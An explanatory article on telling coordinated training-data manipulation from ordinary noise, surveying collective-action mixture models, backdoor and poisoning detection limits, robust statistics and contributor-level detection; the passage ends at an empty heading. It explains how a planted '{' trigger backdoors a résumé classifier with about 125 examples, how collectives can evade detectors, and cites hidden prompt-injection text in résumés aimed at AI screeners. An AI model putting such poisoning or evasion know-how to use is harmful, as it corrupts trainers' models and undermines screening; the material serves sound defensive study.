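# Telling coordinated changes in training data from ordinary noise

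## The problem: one training set, several reasons for a change

People who supply a machine-learning model's training data can agree to change it together so that the model behaves the way they want. Fans do this to promote a singer, and protesters do it to lower a business's ratings. The company that trains the model receives these coordinated changes mixed with typing errors, wrong labels, new trends and unusual but genuine cases. It may want to identify the coordinated changes, but most of the patterns they leave in the data can also arise without coordination.

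A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from. Each example usually has features (the model's input, written x) and a label (the answer it should learn to give, written y). A contributor is any person, account, client or firm whose data enters the set. The training set is a finite sample from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of features and label. A rare character can therefore appear five times in one sample and eleven times in the next by chance.

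Statisticians call a change in the distribution itself a distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts these shifts into three types, which can be illustrated with a model that guesses an applicant's job from a résumé. In a covariate shift, the features change but the right label for any given résumé does not. This happens, for example, when applicants start writing longer résumés. In a label shift, the mix of labels changes, perhaps because more software developers apply, but developers' résumés look the same as before. In a concept shift, the link between features and label changes, so that text which used to go with "web developer" now goes with "software developer". Knowing the type of shift does not tell a trainer why it happened. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that even in a simple setting, a covariate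 shift can have several distinct causes.

### The mixture

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual mathematical form. The base distribution, P0, is the pattern the data would follow if nobody coordinated. A fraction α of the contributors, the share, then forms a collective: a group that follows an agreed rule for changing its data in order to influence the trained model. Applying the rule to ordinary data produces the collective's own distribution, P1. What the trainer sees is the mixture:

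P = (1 − α)P0 + αP1

With probability α, a randomly chosen contributor is a member who followed the rule, and with probability 1 − α, it is someone who just sent in their data. The trainer observes only a sample from P and isn't given P0, P1 or α.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on résumés from a freelancing platform, and a simplified version of their set-up illustrates the formula. Suppose the training set has 25,000 résumés, as theirs did, and half are labelled "software developer", roughly the proportion in their data. The character "{" is rare, and without any plan about 10 résumés would contain it, 5 of them labelled "software developer". Now 125 people agree to insert "{" after every 20 words and label their résumés "software developer". The share α is 125/25,000, or 0.005. The trainer finds 135 résumés with the character, and 130 of them, or 96%, carry the developer label, compared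 with 50% of all the résumés.

The "{" is a planted signal, a feature that a collective adds to its data so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen label. After training, the model labels a nurse as a software developer if her résumé contains "{". In Hardt and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 125 altered résumés were enough to produce this effect consistently.

Some members may not carry the signal at all. When members can change their text but not their labels, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) recommends that those without the target label move their features away from the signal, so that "{" rarely appears with any other label. A trainer who searches for "{" will miss these members.

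People also get instructions wrong. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, made room for this with a second group:

P = α1P1 + α2P2 + (1 − α1 − α2)P0

Here P2 might describe members who inserted "!" or a full stop where the rule required "{", or who scattered "{" at random. Such mistakes are coordination noise. But P2 could also describe infiltrators, or a second collective with its own aims, and the algebra would be the same. Karan and colleagues derive bounds on how often a collective succeeds. Applying such a bound to a real system requires knowing how big each group is and what its data look like. The researchers knew both in their experiments because they had planted the noise themselves.

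They acknowledge this in their limitations passage: "We assumed that we could easily segregate between distributions." They think this assumption may be natural for separate collectives, but that separating out benign noise (deviations that serve no plan, such as recording errors, wrong labels and misread instructions) may be difficult in practice. The paper gives the assumption only one sentence near the end, although quite a lot depends on it.

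### Rival explanations for the same pattern

Go back to the trainer with 135 odd résumés, 130 of them labelled "software developer". A collective is one explanation. Here are the others, each of which could produce roughly the same numbers:

- Members of a collective misread its instructions. The organisers may have asked for a different character altogether, in which case the "{" résumés are the botched fringe of a larger plan that the trainer has not noticed.
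- The applicants share a template or a tool. A coding school gives its graduates a résumé layout with a decorative "{" in it, and its graduates are mostly developers.
- Somebody labelled the data badly. An annotator, or a crude keyword rule, takes any "{" for program code and files the résumé under "software developer".
- The world changed. Employers start asking developers for code samples, and code is full of braces. This is natural drift, a real change over time that the model should follow.

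The shared-tool explanation is plausible. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user named Patrik complained that GPT-5 had begun to put a rare, very thin space character where ordinary spaces belonged, and other users reported the same. These are only user reports, and OpenAI gave no explanation in the thread. If they are right, thousands of strangers could have pasted such text into their résumés and added the same rare character without knowing it.

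Natural drift can also be fast enough to look coordinated. In April 2023 the platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about 5 million letters and found that the correlation between a closely fitted letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month, and it also affected letters that workers wrote without the button. A model trained on the older data to predict callbacks would have become out of date without any coordination between workers. Cui and colleagues had logs of who clicked the button and when, which is far more information than a trainer has from text alone. Even so, to attribute the better fit of the letters to the button, they had to assume that the effect of GPT-4, released a month earlier, had already levelled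 off.

Sometimes the trainer causes the change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A general internet fashion should have spread fairly evenly, but an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of the uses and only 2.5% of responses. The investigators traced the habit to a reward in OpenAI's own training that favoured creature metaphors, and they found many uses of the word in data used to train a later model. The clustering was good evidence against a broad trend, but it would have been no evidence against a collective, since a collective's data cluster too. The investigators settled the question because they had access to the training process, whereas a trainer trying to explain a pattern in outsiders' résumés has no such access to the outsiders.

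### Change, coordination and intent

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the data changed, whether contributors acted together, and whether they meant harm. The data can change without any coordination, and contributors can coordinate without meaning harm.

Even the direction of a change can depend on whether one measures a count or a share. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a machine reads but a human cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. About 1% had some. In a Duke University article on the work, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) writes that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. In the study, the proportion of such résumés fell over that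 period, from around 1.5% to about 1.0%, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants had become more cautious. The total volume of applications was growing, so the count rose while the share, which is α in the mixture formula, fell.

These applicants change their data to get a better outcome from a model, which is called strategic adaptation. They aim to influence the model that reads their own application, not the training of a future one. Nothing in the study shows that they agreed on anything. Kingery quotes one of the researchers, Tianlong Chen, on the TikTok and YouTube videos that teach the trick and the free templates that generate the hidden text. Hundreds of people who follow the same video will produce similar résumés without ever having been in touch. An insurer can also adapt strategically on its own, by recording more diagnoses if a payment model rewards them.

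People coordinate for good, bad and neutral reasons. In 2019, DoorDash delivery drivers organised #DeclineNow, a campaign to raise their earnings by turning down orders below a minimum payment. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years among online fans and studied 43 core fans who mobilise millions of others to influence platforms' algorithms. State propaganda networks and newsrooms also coordinate. Ng and Magelinski (2022), in *Online Synchronization, the Synchronized Action Framework and Case Studies*, describe 12 accounts of the Australian network 7News that posted the same message a total of 180 times with identical time stamps. A detector of synchronised posting readily flags these accounts, even though they are posting local news.

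*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, separates actors, their actions and their intent. Only the actions are reliably visible. An observer has to infer the intent, which people may conceal for good or bad reasons. The survey also treats authenticity (whether actors are who they say they are) and harm as independent. Arab Spring protesters hid their identities from their governments and were largely harmless, while hate groups can organise under their real names. The survey adds that some fans converge on the same behaviour without any agreement, so knowing that fans were responsible does not show whether they coordinated.

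People disagree about which coordinated groups are harmful. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok reserved many tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then did not come, which left rows of empty seats. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this under its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. The rally's organisers presumably considered it harmful. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports good results for finding coordinated groups but only limited ones for telling harmless groups from harmful ones, and notes that some scholars treat very strong coordination as malicious.

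Machine learning terms have the same ambiguity. A security engineer would say that the "{" in the résumés triggers a backdoor, which is a link between a trigger and a chosen output that is planted through training data and inactive on ordinary inputs. The engineer would call planting it poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour against the trainer's wishes. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques are closely related to these, but they call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" and regard the people who contribute the same altered résumés as legitimately pursuing their interests.

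### What each side would do with the answer

A trainer can keep suspicious examples, down-weight them (let each one count for less in training), remove them, or investigate before deciding. The right choice depends on the cause. If the data has drifted naturally, the trainer should keep it, since deleting it would leave the model out of date. If the cause is a template, the trainer should strip out the "{" and keep the résumés, and if the labels are bad, the examples need new ones. If a collective is behind the change, removing the examples protects the trainer's model, though a platform might reasonably decide that its workers' concerns have merit. Removing examples by keyword can also discard legitimate ones. When OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

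A collective needs to know whether a trainer can recognise its data, because a trainer who can may discard them. If 150 people signed up and the model has not changed, the organisers also need to know whether members applied the rule incorrectly, a rival group is working against them or ordinary data are outweighing the signal. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) defines measures for the last two: how strongly another collective's data tie the signal to a different label, and how far people outside the collectives could counteract it. Detection also matters to people who belong to no collective. Ng and Magelinski warn that unrestricted detection of coordination can shift power from the public to the agencies that monitor it, with minority communities most exposed.

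### Counting the mistakes

A detector produces a false positive when it flags an ordinary example and a false negative when it misses a coordinated one. Its precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are coordinated, and its recall is the fraction of coordinated examples that it flags.

Suppose the trainer flags all 130 résumés that have both a "{" and the developer label. If 125 come from the collective, precision is 125/130, or 96%, and recall is 100%. If another 25 members misread the rule and typed full stops, recall drops to 125/150, or 83%, and the trainer cannot notice the drop. If there was never a collective and the coding school's template accounts for them all, all 130 flags are false positives and precision is zero, even though the rule and the flagged résumés are the same as in the other two cases.

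Rarity makes detection harder, because even a small error rate among many innocent people can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 10,000 résumés, including 100 that their own two detectors and a human reviewer agreed contained hidden text. DataSentinel, a general-purpose detector, found 87 of the 100 but flagged well over 9,000 résumés in total. Its precision was 0.9%, while choosing résumés at random would have given about 1%. PromptArmor, another general-purpose detector, had a precision of 58% but found only 7 of the 100.

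Calculating either ratio also requires someone to know the right answers. Zhang and colleagues counted a flag as correct only if a reviewer judged the hidden text to be an intentional attempt to manipulate the screening. Of 100 résumés that only their rule-based detector had flagged, 40 failed this review, typically because the text was decorative and matched the background colour, or was a scrap of watermark from file-conversion software. The other 60 passed, but Chen told Kingery that the team ascribes no malicious intent to the applicants, since some may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. A reviewer cannot tell from the finished résumé which applicants knew about the text.

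## Proofs about pooled data: why examples alone do not show who coordinated

Many training sets come with no record of who supplied which example. Someone may have scraped the résumés from a website, or a data vendor may have removed the names. The trainer of such pooled data can count how often a pattern occurs and compare examples with each other, but cannot check whether two examples came from the same person. For such data, a few lines of algebra can prove that the examples alone cannot reveal a collective, however many examples there are.

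### One mixture, many possible collectives

Start with the true mixture, P = (1 − α)P0 + αP1, and pick any smaller share α' between 0 and α. Now pretend that the collective has only this smaller share, and count the rest of its data as ordinary. The new base distribution is

P0' = ((1 − α)P0 + (α − α')P1) / (1 − α')

This is a legitimate probability distribution, because neither weight is negative and the weights (1 − α) and (α − α') add up to 1 − α', which the division turns into 1. Mixing it with the smaller collective gives

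(1 − α')P0' + α'P1 = (1 − α)P0 + (α − α')P1 + α'P1 = P

So the trainer would see exactly the same mixture. If α' is 0, P0' equals P, which means there is no collective and ordinary people behave this way.

Here are three accounts of where the 135 résumés with "{" in the earlier example came from:

| Assumed share α' | Members of the collective | Other contributors | Others who used "{" | Of those, labelled "software developer" |
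|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (the truth) | 125 | 24,875 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 50 | 24,950 | 85 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 135 | 130 |

Every row adds up to the same 135 résumés and 130 developer labels. A trainer may find the last row implausible, since it requires 96% of the ordinary people who type "{" to be developers. But that is a belief about ordinary applicants, and a coding school's template could make it true. Collecting more data doesn't help. With 25 million résumés, every count in the table would be about a thousand times larger, and all three rows would still fit the data.

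The proof works because P0 can be anything. To identify coordination, the trainer has to know something from outside the pool, such as which examples share a contributor, what ordinary data look like, or what the collective planned.

Suppose the trainer has read the organisers' instructions and therefore knows P1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that even then the share is not identifiable without further assumptions. It does define an identifiable quantity, the maximal proportion, which is the largest share of P that could come from P1. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives this as the smallest ratio of a set's probability under P to its probability under P1, across all sets S of examples that the collective might produce. In the example, S can be the résumés with both "{" and the developer label. All of the members' résumés are in S,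 and so are 130 of the trainer's 25,000, so the share is at most 0.0052, or 130 people. This is only an upper bound, and the data are still consistent with zero members.

The ceiling equals the true share only under a condition called irreducibility, which both papers credit to Blanchard and colleagues (2010). It requires that the base distribution contain no hidden portion of P1, which means that members must produce some kind of example that ordinary contributors practically never do. A template that puts "{" after every 20 words of a developer's résumé would violate the condition. The trainer has to assume irreducibility because it is a claim about P0, and the trainer sees only P.

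### Triggers that nobody planted

The algebra doesn't show that ordinary data ever look like planted data in practice. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result were more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. The hat is a backdoor trigger by the usual definition. But a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and "cat" is the right label, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag it.

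Their other example involves no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on the original ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, in which adding antlers to other animals and objects made models more likely to answer "deer", though nobody had planted that trigger either.

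They conclude that detecting backdoors without assumptions is an ill-defined task, and they identify the assumptions behind existing defences:

- Some defences assume that altered examples sit apart from clean ones in the model's internal representation. An attacker who knows this can make them overlap.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which a hat need not have.
- Some assume that altered examples do not improve accuracy on clean data. Attacks that leave the labels correct can break this assumption.
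- Some assume that the features a model needs for good accuracy occur in more examples than an attacker can alter. In real data, many useful features are rare.

The last failure matters most for honest minorities. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training set rapidly improves accuracy on that breed. A defence that ignores anything with few examples would ignore the breed as well as the backdoor.

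Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they build a detection algorithm on that assumption. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the weaker one. This makes sense for a security engineer, who wants to know whether anyone could exploit the model. It is much less useful for finding out whether people coordinated, because the 130 résumés have the same effect on the model whether they came from a protest or a school's template.

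The tennis ball argument applies directly to data without hostile contributors, since it never involved any. But it demonstrates the point with only a handful of triggers and gives no estimate of how common natural triggers are.

### No detector works against every plan

Even if years of records told a trainer exactly what ordinary data look like, that knowledge would not always be enough to detect a backdoor. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a set-up in which a coin flip decides whether N training examples come from the ordinary distribution, P0, alone or from a mixture in which a share α comes from a backdoor distribution, Pb. The detector must determine which. Guessing has an error rate of ½.

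Detection gets easier as the detector is given more information. In the hardest version, it gets only the trained model and some clean examples. In the two intermediate versions, it gets the training data and either clean examples or an exact description of P0. In the easiest version, it gets the training data and exact descriptions of both P0 and Pb. Pichler and colleagues prove their impossibility result for a detector given the training data and an exact description of P0, so the result also applies to detectors given less information.

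Pichler and colleagues also require P0 and Pb to be very different. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance between P0 and Pb must be at least 1 − β, where β can be as small as 0.001.

Their "no-free-lunch" theorem concerns K, the number of different examples that could possibly occur. If K is infinite and β is above zero, then for every detector there are distributions on which it does no better than a coin flip. If K is finite, an error rate of e requires at least this many examples:

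N ≥ ½ log(2e) + √(¼ log²(2e) + (βK − 1) log(1/(2e)))

For a fixed error rate, the minimum grows roughly with the square root of βK.

The proof is a version of the birthday problem. Let P0 be uniform over K values. An attacker picks a secret list of M of these values at random and draws all N backdoored examples from it. To anyone without the list, each example looks like a random draw from all K values. Only repeated values can reveal the difference, because a short list tends to produce a repeat sooner than a long one. If no entry on the list comes up twice, the sample looks exactly like clean data, so the error rate is at least ½ exp(−N²/(M − N)). With a list of a million values and 100 examples, this minimum is 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With 1,000 examples it falls to about 18%.

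Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum N for familiar data sets, with an error rate of 10% and β at 0.001. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, would need on the order of ten examples. Adult, a table of census records, would need at least a billion, and ImageNet would need at least 10 to the power of 181,252.

When K is very small, detection is possible. A detector can compare the observed frequencies with P0 and raise an alarm if the total variation distance reaches α(1 − β)/2. This achieves any error rate e that satisfies

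e > 2K exp(−2Nα²(1 − β)²/K²)

Suppose the trainer reduces each résumé to two yes-or-no facts, whether it contains "{" and whether its label is "software developer". Then K is 4, and at a share of 0.005 the formula guarantees an error rate of 10% with about 1.4 million résumés. This guarantee is extremely cautious. A trainer who knew that only about 5 of 25,000 résumés should have both features could easily notice 130 without the theorem. But the trainer would first have to know to count "{". Even then, the count would show only that the data no longer follow P0, which a new template or a change in hiring fashion would also cause. The set-up allows only clean and backdoored data, so it does not account for benign changes.

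The theorem is also less alarming than it sounds, because it doesn't require the hidden data to have any useful effect on the model. In the birthday construction, a model trained on 100 values from the secret list has no way to recognise the other 999,900, so a collective that hid its data this well would gain almost nothing from it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about backdoors triggered according to a secret rule that enters training only through the labels. The training procedure is a method for learning the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's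 and defender's success rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

That helps a defender who already has examples marked as triggers or non-triggers, but a trainer trying to explain 135 unusual résumés has no such marks. Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that one exists.

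An attacker who knows the detector can be effective and still go undetected. Pichler and colleagues give an example with points in two dimensions, where the detector tests the data along one fixed direction. The attacker moves points and flips their labels in a way that leaves the tested quantity unchanged. With half of 150 examples backdoored, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test returned a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm. Honest mistakes aren't designed to evade a detector, although they may do so by accident. So for benign noise, the theorem shows only that any given detector would miss some conceivable noise, not that it would miss typical noise.

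Detection is still possible with some knowledge of the plan. If the trainer knows both P0 and Pb, the best method is to calculate how probable the data are with and without the backdoor and choose the more likely explanation. Pichler and colleagues accept that published detectors succeed in specific scenarios, but they complain that almost all of the defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rates for clean ones. For a trainer whose data are probably clean, the false positive rate is the most important number.

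### When honest data are a minority

The collective in the résumé example supplies 0.5% of the data but 93% of the résumés that contain "{". So honest data can be a small minority in the part of the data the trainer is worried about. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied what can be learned when only a fraction h of the data is honest and the rest could be anything.

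Suppose half of the answers in a survey of hourly pay scatter around $30 and the other half around $45 in the same way. If only one half is honest, nothing in the numbers shows which. No algorithm can reliably give the right average, but one can return the list "$30 or $45", which contains it. This approach is called list-decodable learning. The algorithm outputs at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a chosen error of the truth.

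Charikar and colleagues prove that a short list is often enough. For averages of data whose spread in every direction is at most σ, the list needs on the order of 1/h answers, and the best one is within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/h)/h) of the truth. If at least 51% of the data is honest, a single answer is enough. This works because bad data that resemble the honest data can shift the estimate only a little, while bad data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which gets its own entry on the list.

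*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that a longer list can give a more accurate answer. If the honest data follow a normal distribution with the same known spread in every direction, a list of size exp(O(log²(1/h)/ε²)) contains an answer within any chosen distance ε of the true average. Halving ε quadruples the exponent, so the bound on the list's size grows quickly.

To choose from the list, the trainer needs some data it can trust. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, where the trainer has a large untrusted set and a small set of examples known to come from the honest distribution. Choosing among m answers requires on the order of log(m) verified examples, and in some settings one is enough. In the pay survey, a few audited payslips near $30 would be enough to pick the right answer.

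The payslips would show the average, but not why half of the respondents wrote $45. Those people may have agreed to exaggerate, they may be contractors, who really earn more, or the payslips may date from before a pay rise. How useful verified data are depends on whom the trainer chooses to verify and when.

The contractors are a genuine group that an algorithm looking for one true average would treat as bad data. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) covers this case, where the data contain k genuine groups plus a fraction ε of outliers that may outnumber the smallest group. The outliers can then form clusters that look just like small genuine groups. If the smallest group has weight w, the outliers can form about ε/w fake copies of it, so a list that is sure to include every genuine group needs at least k + ε/w entries.

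Their experiment used synthetic data with 12% outliers and 7 genuine groups, the smallest making up 2% of the data. By the formula, a safe list needs 7 + 0.12/0.02 = 13 entries, 6 of which could be fakes. Deleting all the small clusters would remove the genuine minorities, but keeping them all might leave several fabricated ones in the training data.

Dmitriev and colleagues' algorithm gets close to this minimum length when the genuine groups are well separated. The user must specify the size of the smallest group worth finding. The algorithm cannot estimate from the sample how much of the data is honest, for much the same reason that the trainer cannot recover α from the mixture. In the experiments, it clearly outperformed the only earlier method with comparable guarantees, and it matched or outperformed popular clustering methods. The researchers knew the true groups because they had generated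 the data, and they note that this information is hard to get for real data.

The outliers don't have to be hostile, but they do have to cluster like a genuine group. Random typing errors scatter too widely to do that, but errors with a shared cause can cluster without anyone planning it. For example, if several hundred people enter their daily pay in a box meant for hourly pay, their entries will form a neat cluster.

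### What assumptions about noise can buy

Most of these results allow for the worst possible bad data, and benign noise is presumably milder. One difference is that people who make honest mistakes don't look at everyone else's data first. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that this difference matters less than one might expect. Any algorithm that withstands an adversary who must commit to a method of corruption before seeing the sample can be made to withstand one who sees the sample first, by collecting a polynomially larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. But even the adversary who commits in advance can choose the most damaging method, whereas honest mistakes aren't chosen to do damage. So if benign noise is easier to handle, it has to be because of the kinds of errors it contains.

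Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* that how accurately a trainer can estimate an average can depend on the form of the bad data. If a share α of the data can be anything, no method can guarantee an error below the order of α, however much data there is. The trainer can do better if the bad data are shifted copies of honest data, as when some diners rate every restaurant a point too high but otherwise vary like everyone else. If the trainer knows how honest data are distributed around their average, it can use Fourier analysis to separate that variation from the shifts. For many distributions, the error then shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

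The number of examples needed depends heavily on the shape of the scatter. If the scatter is uniform over an interval, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples. For a normal distribution the number grows exponentially in (α/ε)², and for some unusual distributions no amount of data is enough. The method also recovers the average without showing where the shifts came from. A collective whose members all agree to add one point to their honest ratings fits the assumption just as well as diners who rate generously without coordinating.

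*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that a trainer can sometimes certify that a training set is corrupted. The proof assumes that the trainer knows which alterations an attacker might make, that these never change an example's true label, and that some classifier of the type being trained labels all clean data correctly. The trainer looks for a classifier that gets every training example right even after any of these alterations, and one exists if the data is clean. Suppose an attacker adds a special character to many spam emails and labels them "not spam". The classifier has to call spam with the character "not spam" to fit these examples, but "spam" to stay right when the character is added to the ordinary spam in the set. It can't do both, so the errors stay high. With enough data, the trainer either gets a classifier that resists the backdoor or rejects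 the data as corrupted.

This strong result depends on clean data having no wrong labels. A tired annotator who marks ordinary spam as "not spam" also increases the errors, so when honest mistakes are possible, a rejection no longer shows that there was an attacker.

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for whether data fit a model of honest labeling mistakes. It extends a framework from Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), in which an algorithm checks its assumptions before it gives an answer. In the model, the features follow a standard normal distribution, a flat boundary through the origin separates the two true labels, and noise flips each label independently with a probability that can depend on the features but stays a fixed distance below ½. The test must accept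 data that fit this model with high probability. Whenever it accepts, it also certifies that the classifier it returns is close to the best possible one of its type, even if the data did not come from the model.

The test runs in polynomial time if the flip rate is bounded away from ½. At ½, the test would have to distinguish certain structured labels from coin flips, which takes more than polynomial time under standard cryptographic assumptions.

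A rejection shows that one of the test's assumptions failed, but the failed assumption could be about the shape of the features rather than the labels. Acceptance does not rule out a collective either. Suppose that 20% of contributors, with features like everyone else's, agree to submit the opposite of the true label. Every label in the pooled data then has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Careless labelling at a rate of 20% would produce exactly the same distribution, which the test is designed to accept.

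## Proofs about data grouped by contributor: when coordination becomes detectable

Once a trainer knows which labels came from the same person, they can distinguish careless labelling at a rate of 20% from a collective of 20% of contributors who reverse every label. Suppose each contributor supplies 100 labels. If everyone is equally careless, nearly all contributors get between 10 and 30 labels wrong. If there is a collective, four fifths of the contributors get none wrong and the rest get all 100 wrong.

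This does not prove coordination, because people who misread the instructions and swapped the two labels would also get all 100 wrong. But the trainer now knows whose data to investigate, and can limit the damage even without finding out what happened.

### How much harm a corrupt share can do

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the standard model for data grouped by contributor. Its example is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean by a particular typo. One person's phone provides too little data to learn from, and honest people make different typos. A group might also try to make the keyboard learn a correction they chose, much as pranksters once made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

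In the model, each source supplies a batch of b examples. Honest sources draw their examples independently from distributions that lie within a total variation distance ω of the base distribution P0. The remaining share α of the sources can send anything, and can choose it after seeing all the honest batches. The trainer wants to estimate P0. Qiao and Valiant prove that with enough sources, the best achievable error is of the order

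ω + α/√b

If the trainer ignores which source sent each example, the second term is α, as for any pooled data. With a corrupt share of 10%, 100 examples per source and identical honest sources, the error is of order 0.1 for pooled data and 0.01 for data grouped by source.

A yes-or-no case shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the trainer wants to know how often diners give five stars, and half of the pooled ratings are five-star. If 10% of the ratings could be anything, the true rate could be as low as 44.4% (if all the bad ratings were five-star) or as high as 55.6% (if none were). Now suppose each diner has rated 100 meals and 10% of the diners are bad. An honest diner's rate varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a diner who gave five stars all 100 times stands out. Bad diners can blend in by giving five stars 60% of the time when the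 true rate is 50%, but this raises the overall average by only one percentage point. With 400 ratings each, the standard deviation is halved, and so is the harm they can do without standing out. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives this explanation in general form.

Some error remains even with infinitely many sources. In the diners example, Qiao and Valiant's proof would compare two possible true rates, 49.65% and 50.35%. Batches of 100 ratings look so similar under these rates that 10% of the sources can hide the difference. If the true rate is 49.65%, those sources send the kinds of batch that would be more common at 50.35%, and vice versa. The trainer sees exactly the same mixture of batches in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.35 percentage points in one of them. Pooled data has the same kind of ambiguity, but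 grouping makes it much smaller.

Qiao and Valiant proved their error guarantee only when less than 1/900 of sources are corrupt, and their algorithms were too slow for most uses. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, and Jain and Orlitsky independently found faster ones. Jain and Orlitsky's proof holds when up to 40% of sources are corrupt. Their algorithm searches for a set of values, such as "one star or five stars", whose frequency varies more from source to source than chance would explain. It then removes sources at random, favouring those where that frequency is far from the median, until the excess variation is small. Each source it removes has at least a 95% probability of being corrupt.

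The constant in the proven error bound is large, so with 10% of sources corrupt and 100 examples per source, the theorem guarantees only a total variation distance of at most about 0.76, where the maximum possible is 1. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks, but not how large it actually is. The algorithm did better in Jain and Orlitsky's simulations, staying accurate with up to 49% bad sources when there were 200 possible values and 1,000 examples per source. At lower shares, it did about as well as an estimator given the identities of the bad sources. Jain and Orlitsky tried bad data at various distances from the honest data and reported the worst results.

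In *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) give an efficient algorithm with an error of order α√(log(1/α)/b) + ω. For a share α of 10%, the logarithm makes the first term about 1.5 times the theoretical optimum. They also prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot avoid the logarithmic factor in general.

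Larger batches don't reduce ω, the difference between honest sources. If honest diners' habits differ by 5 points, the trainer can still be wrong by about that much after 10,000 ratings from each diner. A bad source only has to resemble an unusual honest one to go undetected. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) makes the same point about a server that combines estimates from several control systems. Its error analysis includes a term for deviations that could be either attacks or natural differences.

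### Judging contributors together

A trainer often cannot judge a contributor by that contributor's data alone. If a language has 10,000 equally common words and an honest contributor supplies a batch of 100 words, at least 9,900 words never appear in the batch, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is at least 0.99. Jain and Orlitsky point out that even a trainer who knows the true distribution therefore cannot generally tell whether a single batch came from it.

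Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, prove that methods which score contributors one by one can fail badly. In their setting, each source supplies b examples with d measurements each, and a trainer wants to estimate the average of each measurement. One common method gives each source a score, drops the sources with high scores and averages the rest. Bad sources can cause an error of order α√(d/b) in any method of this kind. The theoretical minimum for the error they cause is of order α/√b, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or 100 when each example has 10,000 measurements. A method that examines all the sources together comes close to this minimum under certain conditions.

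When many quantities are measured, an honest source's average lies far from the truth by chance, but each source is off in its own direction. Bad sources can lie equally far away in one shared direction. None of them looks unusual alone, but their errors add up instead of cancelling out. A method that examines all the sources together can find them by looking for a direction in which the sources differ more than chance would allow. A collective that follows one rule would produce such a direction, but so would one person with many accounts.

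### Scoring pairs of accounts

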